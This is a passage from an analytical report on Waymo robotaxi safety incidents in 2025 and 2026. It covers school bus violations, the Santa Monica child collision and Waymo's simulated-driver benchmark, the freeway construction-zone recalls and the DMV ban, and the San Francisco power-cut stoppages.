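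Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reviewed the notice in which NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" and that "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA marked Waymo's own count and the total as confidential, leaving eight citations from the Austin district as the only number in the table. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, repeated the district's older figure of 19 and gave six for Atlanta.

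| Place | Period | Cases | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | Austin ISD |
| Not stated | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations linked to the recalled fault | Waymo, in the recall report |
| Austin | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 | Ekbatani |
| Atlanta | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 | Education Week |
| Atlanta | Not stated | 6 | Claims Journal |
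| Austin | Not stated | 8 citations | NHTSA's notice, in Bot Mutiny |

The eight citations might be those that Austin issued after the fix, since the district had recorded five more violations by mid-January and Waymo implies that citations continued until March. This is a guess, and NHTSA may have counted differently.

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but how much the fix helped depends on when they happened, and NHTSA has not published the dates. Suppose NHTSA had found 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. The query opened 50 weeks later, and schools were in session for roughly 35 of those weeks. At the earlier rate, one would expect about 155 incidents in that time, even without any growth in the fleet, so 60 would mean that the fix had prevented most of them. But if all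 60 had happened by the end of March, in about 15 weeks of term, one would expect about 67 without a fix, so the update would have achieved very little.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not check this statement. If Waymo has received no citations, that is good evidence of progress in Austin, provided the school district still films and cites offenders as it did before. Schools there have been in session for about 20 weeks since the end of March, and at the autumn 2025 rate the district would have recorded around 30 violations in that time.

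The statement is weaker evidence about other cities, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and an authority acts on it. Waymo found the first case on its own list without a citation. NHTSA also counts more than citations. Its December request covered any allegation that a Waymo had passed a bus that was loading or unloading, or preparing to, for instance as the stop arm began to extend, so some incidents in its count may not have been illegal.

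The statement also implies that Waymo was still receiving citations in March, about four months after it had reported the fix as complete. Possible causes include wrong answers from remote staff, a fault that the recall did not address, or a flaw in the fix. Each would need a different solution, and NHTSA has not published counts for any of them. The agency has not found that the fix failed. St-Pierre reports that Waymo will answer the agency's questions and wants to keep discussing how recalls should work for driving software that companies update over time.

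### Whether human drivers do worse

In December 2025 Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the company's filing included no rates for human drivers or its own cars.

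The comparison is plausible. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses, and five did so during a single stop on East Oltorf Street, four of them before the Waymo moved. Education Week noted that some of the Austin videos also show human drivers going past. But these scenes are public because a Waymo broke the law in them, and the accounts don't include the number of human drivers who waited, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for either group.

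A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers in the same city would use the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The public notice of the recall query does not give the number.

Mileage is a rough substitute. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, and Austin accounts for 8 percent of its driverless miles through June 2026, which suggests about 150,000 miles a week there. The true figure might be twice that, because the Austin service was new and Waymo's total includes miles driven before it opened. At one violation a week after the fix, Waymo's cars illegally passed a school bus about once every 150,000 to 300,000 miles. At the same rate, human drivers covering 100 million miles a week would have about 330 to 670 recorded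 violations a week.

If the cameras on Austin's buses catch human drivers more often than that, after adjusting for how far people there drive, Waymo's claim was probably right even during the bad weeks of that winter. The district has those records because the same cameras film every vehicle that passes. Waymo could settle this by publishing the human rates that its Safety Board reviewed alongside its own.

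Waymo would have had to recall its software even if its cars passed stopped school buses less often than people do. When NHTSA investigated Waymos that hit gates and chains, it compared them with a competent driver, and a competent driver stops for a school bus. Waymo's board seems to have accepted a similar standard, since it recalled the software after reviewing how often people illegally pass school buses.

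## The child struck near a Santa Monica school, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. That same day, the NTSB began investigating Waymos that had passed school buses in Austin. The crash led to two more federal investigations and to an argument over Waymo's claim that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder.

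### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report released on 3 March. At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, a Waymo dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school. The car, now empty, turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

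Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She then crossed the road quickly between that vehicle and the one in front, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Suburban, a tall SUV, was between her and the approaching Waymo. The Waymo braked from 17 mph but hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from the car's left and already crossed most of its width, so with a fraction of a second more she might have got clear.

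The girl fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

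The speed limit where the car struck the child was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, written after a site visit but before the NTSB's report, wrongly placed the crash in the 15-mph zone and concluded that the car was speeding. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had probably broken the 15-mph limit moments before the crash. That is possible, but a car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph within about 14 feet under ordinary acceleration. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15-mph zone.

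### How the crash was reported

Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash and filed the report that the Standing General Order requires on 28 January, the last day allowed. It also published a blog post that day, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001. These are the main differences between the public accounts:

| | Waymo's post, 28 January | NHTSA's opening notice, 28 January | NTSB's preliminary report, 3 March |
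|---|---|---|---|
| School | Not mentioned | Within two blocks, during drop-off | In a school zone |
| Speed limit | Not given | Not given | 25 mph, just past a 15-mph zone |
| Speed before braking | About 17 mph | Not given | 17 mph |
| Speed at impact | Under 6 mph | Not given | Not given |
| What the girl came from behind | A tall SUV | A double-parked SUV | A Suburban in a queue at a stop sign |
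| Injuries | She stood up and walked away | Minor, according to Waymo | Minor, no medical transport |

*A commitment to transparency and road safety* (Waymo, 2026) does not mention that the crash happened near a school. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all reasons for a driver to slow down. Waymo is the only source for the impact speed. The NTSB had video from the car and from a school security camera but did not give a speed.

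The NTSB's report describes the sequence of events and leaves the probable cause to be determined later. Santa Monica Next reported that the board had concluded the robotaxi did not behave recklessly, but the board had reached no such conclusion.

Police told Axios that first responders had evaluated the girl and reported no injuries (*Robot vs. human*, 2026). But Waymo had reported minor injuries to NHTSA, so the crash is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in the company's published total through June 2026. KQED found in federal records that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

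### The model behind Waymo's claim

Waymo wrote that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes the model, called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict), as a consistent, always attentive driver who does not exist in the human population. In its routine tests, Waymo requires new software to do at least as well as NIEON in each group of scenarios, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury.

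NIEON has no fixed reaction time. Waymo's researchers reasoned that drivers respond when something surprises them, and that they respond faster when the surprise is sudden. For each type of conflict, the researchers mark when the surprising event begins and when it ends, and call the interval the ramp-up time. They then fit a straight line to data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

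When a child darts out from behind an SUV, the ramp-up time is short, so the expected response is quick. Changing the intercept in the response-time model is much like choosing a faster or slower group of drivers. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Waymo uses a smaller intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, so its cars have to match a quicker driver.

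Once the simulated driver responds, the braking builds over about 0.3 seconds to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Waymo also simulates swerving left and right and keeps whichever result is best, whereas a real driver would have to choose. NIEON is therefore a demanding benchmark for reflexes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested it in 16 conflicts from their reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler. NIEON avoided 10 of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 12.

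However, the simulated driver's speed before the conflict is set to match the Waymo's. Waymo's 14 mph figure therefore estimates the speed at which an attentive person would have hit the girl after approaching as the Waymo did, at 17 mph. Scanlon and colleagues describe NIEON as a tool for evaluating collision avoidance only, and they list "managing occlusions", meaning care around things that block the view, among the precautions it does not test. Waymo's post left out that qualification. The peer review covered the model but not its application to this crash, for which Waymo gave only the result.

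### What the approach speed does to the result

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the 17 mph. For a car braking at a constant rate:

impact speed² = approach speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

At NIEON's maximum braking, slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes about 10 feet, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes a little under 4. By Waymo's figures, its car started braking about 6 feet sooner than the simulated human would have. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in about a quarter of a second, which is a believable advantage for a computer over an attentive person.

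Waymo has not said how far away the girl was when she came into view. If the simulated human took one second to respond, an impact at 14 mph implies about 29 feet, and the Waymo would have taken about 0.75 seconds. The table keeps that distance and those response times and changes only the approach speed:

| Approach speed | Attentive human | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph | Hits her at 24 mph |
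| 20 mph | Hits her at 20 mph | Hits her at 15 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops 3 feet short |
| 12 mph | Stops 5 feet short | Stops 10 feet short |

At 15 mph, a human driver would cover 22 feet in the second before braking, which leaves less than 7 feet to brake in. The car would hit her at 8 mph, not much faster than the Waymo did after braking from 17 mph. Driving 2 mph slower would therefore have helped nearly as much as the computer's faster response, and a Waymo driving at 15 mph would probably not have touched her.

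These figures are only illustrative. They ignore the time brakes take to reach full force, and a slower car would have been somewhere else when the girl ran out. But for any assumed response time between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds, a human driver approaching at 15 mph hits her at 5 to 9 mph, and one approaching at 12 mph stops in time.

By the same arithmetic, a driver doing a legal 25 mph would have hit the child before touching the brakes. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed.

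### Which human driver to compare with

Koopman objects that a good driver would not have been doing 17 mph there. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he applied his usual standard of the careful driver and argued that a child appearing between cars at school drop-off is an ordinary event. NIEON cannot capture this because it applies only once there is a conflict to react to. He told Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route, and pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records.

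The disagreement is about what counts as reasonable driving. Waymo's researchers defended NIEON as a benchmark by arguing that reasonable human behaviour means being attentive and unimpaired. Koopman would add anticipation. Waymo also values anticipation when it describes its own software. It gave slowing early for a turning car as an example of how the software avoided some of Chandler's fatal crashes in simulation.

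The newsletter Changing Lanes gave good general replies to Koopman. It thought Waymo's claim about impact speed was almost certainly true, and warned that if people define reasonable caution only after a crash, every crash becomes the robot's fault. Companies that have to justify their speed after every incident might also avoid busy streets, leaving them to human drivers who are sometimes drunk or distracted. But the newsletter conceded that the worry about hindsight carries little weight in this case, because any experienced driver would recognise the warning signs. It suggested setting requirements in advance for obvious places such as school zones during operating hours.

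Koopman has the better argument about this crash. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and slowing by a few miles per hour would have added almost no time to its trip. Nobody knows how fast careful people drive on that block at 8:30 in the morning. College Towns estimated, after a Saturday visit, that a reasonable driver could reach at most about 20 mph between the stop signs, and said drivers should creep at drop-off. Measuring traffic speeds there on a few school mornings would do more to settle the question than another simulation.

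It is unclear whether the Waymo was driving at 17 mph out of caution or was still accelerating towards 25 mph after its turn. Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, the Reference Driver or ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs about what others might do, and Waymo says it can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. Such a driver is much closer to Koopman's standard. Waymo has not published a ReD result for the Santa Monica crash. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, but outsiders would still need the car's data to simulate the crash. Waymo employed several of the researchers and partly funded Delft's share of the work, according to the competing-interests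 statement in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025).

### The two investigations

NHTSA opened PE26001 to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, essentially the same question Koopman raised. The agency is also examining how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the fifth-generation system.

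The agency then sent Waymo a long request for information. It asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone, how Waymo maps those zones and sets speeds in them, and how the cars recognise children and groups of children. It also asked for video of the crash alongside the path the software had planned, which should show whether the software had planned to speed up. Waymo has replied, but its answers are blank in the public copy. No closure or upgrade to an engineering analysis had appeared by early December 2026, so the evaluation still seems to be open.

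The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. California's DMV and Highway Patrol also met with Waymo to review the crash, and the DMV told KQED that it was working with both federal agencies.

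## Flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, 2026

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026, two in the spring and two in November. It had repaired every affected car before filing each of its earlier recalls, including the one for school buses, which made those recalls easy to dismiss as paperwork. It filed three of the 2026 recalls before it had a finished fix, and in the meantime it kept its cars off some or all of the roads where the fault was dangerous.

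| Recall | Vehicles | What led to it | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 3,791 | One car, 20 April | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | 13 cars, 11 April to 18 May | In development, installed by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | 11 cars, 1 October to 9 November | In development, with freeways off limits |
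| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | A collision | Installed by 6 November |

These filings are also some of the best public evidence of how fast the fleet is growing.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, but Waymo left both this and the name of the city out of its chronology.

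The car's sensors had detected the water, so the fault was in the software's response. Waymo described the defect as a tendency, on higher-speed roads, to slow without stopping for a lane that might be impassable. It left the form's entry for the cause blank. The cause was probably a compromise like the one behind the utility pole recall. A car that stopped for every sheet of standing water on a fast road would risk being hit from behind, and sensors that detect the surface of muddy water cannot easily measure its depth. Slowing down is reasonable for a large puddle, but it does not protect a car from a flood that can carry it away.

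The same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 vehicles, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, far sooner than it had for school buses or for gates and chains. The board acted after one event with nobody aboard, presumably because a passenger in the same car could have drowned.

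Waymo called the restrictions an interim remedy and wrote that it was developing a final one. In its reply letter, NHTSA marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report describing it. It is unclear whether Waymo has since delivered a final remedy.

### Freeway construction zones

On the day of the flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee also began to review a problem on Phoenix freeways. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April had driven past signs closing an entrance ramp and into construction zones. Planned closures like these should be the easiest to avoid, because the road authority knows about them in advance and a company can mark them on its maps. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had changed how its operations learned of and responded to closures.

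On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones from the adjacent lane into closed freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

As an example of the second cause, suppose a truck ahead of the Waymo brakes hard. The next lane is closed and empty, and its cones stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them. If the software gives the truck much more weight than the cones, it will rate the closed lane as the safest place to go. Once inside, the car has a clear road ahead and little to make it slow down. The truck is hypothetical, since Waymo did not name the hazards its cars were avoiding. The school bus fault was similar, because the software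 ranked getting out of the bus's way above staying stopped. Such a ranking can work well for millions of miles before the car meets a situation where the order is wrong.

At least one of the Bay Area entries may have had passengers. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* included a couple's account of riding in a Waymo that sped through a construction zone with police following. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, dated the ride to May, but neither article links it to the seven cars in the recall report.

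The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it did this voluntarily while it made improvements. The Safety Board reviewed the issue on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, Waymo's report was dated 12 June, within the five-day limit. The first version that NHTSA posted is dated 17 June, so the date on a posted copy can be several days later than the filing. This may also explain the apparently late report on gates and chains.

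In that first version, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and extra operating procedures. It filed a fuller version on 2 July, after the repair. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there, which fits the couple's account of police behind their car. Separately, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one.

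Several of these measures apply only after a car is already inside a construction zone, so Waymo evidently did not expect the update to keep every car out. The company began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

### The same fault in the autumn

Waymos entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three of those entries probably happened on 5 November, when three cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes that incident and another the next day, when a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers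 running a traffic break.

In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead of them where crews can clear debris or a crash. Hogan said in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a traffic break confused him after he moved to California, but that he naturally slowed down and stayed behind the officers. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder to get by. Video shows an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

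Waymo changed its software that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall report quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, on 9 November, three more cars drove into freeway lanes marked as closed with cones.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told Rivers that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment in them. The DMV also judged that Waymo's earlier corrective measures had not solved the problem.

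The order became public only on 17 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country, although the DMV has no authority outside California. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Two days later Waymo reported to NHTSA that all 4,488 of its driverless cars had a defect in how they handled closed lanes. Keeping the same cars on freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida would have been hard to justify.

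Waymo described the events mildly, as "recent freeway construction zone encounters" in a statement reported by FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026), and as "largely isolated incidents" to Potter's publication, Motor1. They were probably rare as a share of all freeway trips, but "isolated" is a poor word for them because they happened in clusters, with five cars in one day in Phoenix, seven in one day in the Bay Area, and three on each of two days in November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, just as two Waymos made the same mistake with the towed pickup.

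### Whether the June repair worked

In the spring, before the June update, 13 cars entered closed lanes or construction zones in 38 days, counting from the first entry to the last. In the autumn, after the update, 11 did so in 40 days. The rate per freeway mile may have fallen, because the fleet had grown by nearly a fifth since April and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate that rate, because the company does not publish its freeway mileage.

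The recall reports list no entries for the 14 weeks between the return to freeways on 25 June and 1 October. If there were no incidents in that period, the repair worked for a while and then something changed, such as a later software release or a new round of roadworks. A release had made the cars worse before, when the August 2025 update caused the school bus violations. But Waymo may have begun its count on 1 October, in which case the total of 11 is too low. The spring total may also be incomplete, since the committee restricted freeway driving after considering "these and other events", according to the June report.

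Waymo limited the June recall to its fifth-generation cars, which it described as the ones capable of driving on freeways without a human. The November recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations. Wilkins reports that cars of both generations were involved in the incidents, so the newer hardware did not remove the problem.

The school bus remedy prompted a recall query from NHTSA, but Waymo itself filed a second recall for closed lanes, five months after the first. It told Reuters that this one concerns "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving there, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Lane closures are unusual for one car, but a fleet that uses freeways in five metropolitan areas encounters them every day.

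### Officers directing traffic by hand

The other recall Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Waymo told Reuters that its car had followed the officer's directions, but that something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to the summary of Rivers' article, the fault was a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

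Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped when the officer told it to, lost sight of the officer, perhaps behind a passing truck, and then drove on as if the instruction had ended. A human driver would remember the officer and wait. Software can do this too, but only if its engineers have specified how long an instruction lasts after the officer disappears from view. If the software follows the instruction for too long, the car blocks the intersection after the officer has left. Waymo has not described how the corrected software decides how long to wait. Claims Journal does not report when or where the collision happened, or whether anyone was hurt.

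As in earlier recalls, Waymo filed notice after making the repair. It finished installing the update on 6 November and filed 13 days later.

Hogan argued that such cases are the hard part of driving for robotaxis. Most driving follows written rules, but people also wave each other through, and police temporarily override the signs. He said the software will also have to handle directions from someone who is not a police officer, or from an officer who sends the car onto a road it is not allowed to use. A car that obeys everyone who waves would be easy to misdirect, but one that obeys only people it can identify as police would ignore road workers and volunteers directing traffic after a crash.

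NHTSA asked in June 2024 how Waymo's cars responded to cones and police officers, as part of an investigation it closed in July 2025. Sixteen months later Waymo recalled its whole fleet for faults in both responses. The agency had therefore asked about the relevant behavior, although its questions covered all roads and the newer faults may have arisen since.

### Why nobody was hurt, and why regulators acted anyway

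Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries and mentioned none in its account of the 13 spring entries. This is probably partly because the defect affected where the cars went but not their ability to detect people and equipment. Hogan similarly did not expect the traffic break to have ended too badly, because he thought Waymos were good at avoiding collisions. Freeway closures also tend to be long, with workers in only part of them, so a car can travel some distance inside the cones without meeting anyone.

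Neither reason is much comfort at freeway speeds. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Waymo's simulations of an attentive driver use hard braking of 8.3 metres per second squared, and the Santa Monica figures imply a response time of roughly 0.75 seconds for the Waymo there. With that braking and response time, a car travelling at 65 mph needs about 240 feet to stop. If a worker stepped out from behind a truck 150 feet ahead, the car would hit the worker at about 47 mph. At 45 mph, it would stop with around 20 feet to spare. This difference is why it matters that the June update made Waymo's cars slow down inside the closures, though Waymo has not published their speeds there.

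The record of 24 entries without a reported collision also leaves room for a good deal of risk. If each entry had the same chance *p* of ending in a collision, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none would be

chance of no collision in 24 entries = (1 − *p*)^24

This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.12, so the record is compatible with a collision in up to one in eight entries. The real limit is higher, because three cars that follow one another through the same gap in the cones are not independent trials.

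The 24 entries happened over about 25 weeks, excluding the weeks in early summer when Waymo had stopped freeway driving. That is around 50 a year. If even one entry in 50 ended in a collision, there would be about one collision a year. With the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, there would be four or five a year, assuming that freeway driving grew in proportion and nothing else changed. The one-in-50 rate is an assumption, but a regulator would not want to wait for collisions to find out the true rate.

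People working in a closed lane also rely on every driver to stay out, so they turn their backs to traffic and park equipment across lanes. Similarly, during a traffic break, officers hold back traffic so that someone further on can walk into the road, and a single car that gets past can reach that person without warning.

The law allowed both regulators to act on this kind of risk. A federal recall does not require an injury, as Waymo's first three recalls had shown. The DMV can move faster than NHTSA, which has to build a case that a defect exists. The DMV only had to add a condition to an existing permit, which it did six days after the cars entered the closure near Burlingame.

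It also imposed a narrower sanction than in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely. Waymo could still carry passengers on every surface street in its California service areas. That seems proportionate, since Waymo's cars had injured nobody in a closed lane and the problem occurred on only one kind of road.

As Potter noted, Waymo has pointed to its overall safety record in disputes like this one, including its 95 percent reduction in serious crashes. Those figures do not address the DMV's concern, partly because the human benchmark covers only surface streets, and partly because crash rates do not count cases where a car enters a construction zone without hitting anything.

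### Keeping cars off the road as a remedy

Waymo can respond to a defect by restricting when and where its cars drive, because it owns every car and decides where each one goes. An ordinary carmaker could not keep its customers from driving in the rain for long. Restrictions are fast to apply and need no new driving software, which might introduce another fault. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo had limits in place on every car within the day, but its freeway software took four weeks from the Bay Area entries to the start of installation.

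The weakness is that a partial restriction works only if somebody predicts correctly where the hazard will be. Waymo can identify low-lying roads and check the forecast, but a storm drain can also block in light rain. It can mark planned closures on a map, but nobody announces a traffic break in advance. The freeway record shows how the narrower measures fared:

| Waymo's measure | Next known entries into closed freeway lanes |
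|---|---|
| From 20 April: freeway limits until it handled known closures better | Seven cars on 18 May |
| 16 to 29 June: new software, then a return to freeways | Eight from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November: software change to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three cars on 9 November |
| 17 November: no driverless freeway trips | None reported by 30 November |

The entries in May differed from those in Phoenix, so the April measures may have solved the problem they addressed. The November change is harder to defend. Waymo made it the day after three cars drove into the closure on US 101, five months after a recall for the same behaviour, and kept its cars on freeways while it found out whether the change was enough. Halting freeway driving completely on 6 November would have prevented the entries three days later. In May, after seven cars entered closed lanes in one day, the committee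 stopped relying on partial measures and restricted freeway driving until engineers found the causes.

Restricting the cars also doesn't settle how to decide when they are ready to return. Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. Waymo may still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but a month of ordinary test driving without entering a closed lane would be almost no evidence of a fix. In the autumn the whole fleet entered a closed lane about once every four days, so a test fleet driving a hundredth as far on freeways would do so about once a year even if Waymo had fixed nothing. To get useful evidence, Waymo would have to seek out closures, build its own with cones and patrol cars on a closed track, or replay the 24 known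 entries in simulation with the new software in control.

The DMV has not set a date for deciding. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

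## The San Francisco power cut and other incidents that crash data leave out

Waymo eventually had to file recalls after its cars passed school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes, and much of the public record of those incidents comes from the filings. There is less public record of cars that stop in the road and block ambulances, because they have usually hit nothing and Waymo has filed no recall for the problem. The best-documented case is the power cut of Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity.

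### How the cars got stuck

Nobody seems to have published how many traffic signals went dark. SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025), a post by the city's transport agency, mentions "many intersections" but gives no number. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 dark signals, but this figure counts the times its cars crossed one, so a single busy junction could account for hundreds.

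Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases it also requests confirmation from remote assistance, and the car waits for an answer before going. This caution makes sense for a single car, because a signal that looks dark may be broken or may have a red lamp hidden from view, and treating a red light as a stop sign could be deadly. Waymo introduced these checks early on, when its fleet was small.

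Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which had asked for an explanation. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars, more than a quarter of its national fleet, were in the affected area at some point. From about noon, the cars handled dark traffic signals without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and the answers took longer.

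A queue like this grows quickly once requests outnumber answers. If it starts empty and staff answer in order, a car that asks for help *t* minutes into the overload waits

wait = *t* × (request rate ÷ answering rate − 1)

On an ordinary day, Waymo's cars need help at different times and places, so about 70 people can serve 3,000 cars. In a power cut, hundreds of cars send the same request at once. If requests arrive 20 percent faster than staff can answer them, a car that requests help 10 minutes after the backlog begins waits 2 minutes, and one that does so after 55 minutes waits 11. The 20 percent figure is hypothetical, as Waymo has not published the real rates.

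Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the area that day. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Some had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, cars would have been held up this long at no more than about 23 percent of the 7,000 crossings. The county's transportation authority reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled (SFCTA, 2026), but that is the number of stops, and cars in the area averaged about two each.

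After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, a company spokesperson said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

### What the blocked streets did to emergency crews

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the police, the fire department and the 911 dispatchers as well. Put together with Waymo's, it gives this sequence:

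| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | First signal outages |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where they have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
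| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew in Chinatown |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them in all. One dispatcher was on a call for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Dispatchers were handling about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day, though the large majority had nothing to do with Waymo. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

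Suspending rides did not immediately clear the streets. Cars already waiting at signals that had lost power stayed there, and the others presumably still had to cross junctions without working signals to reach a depot.

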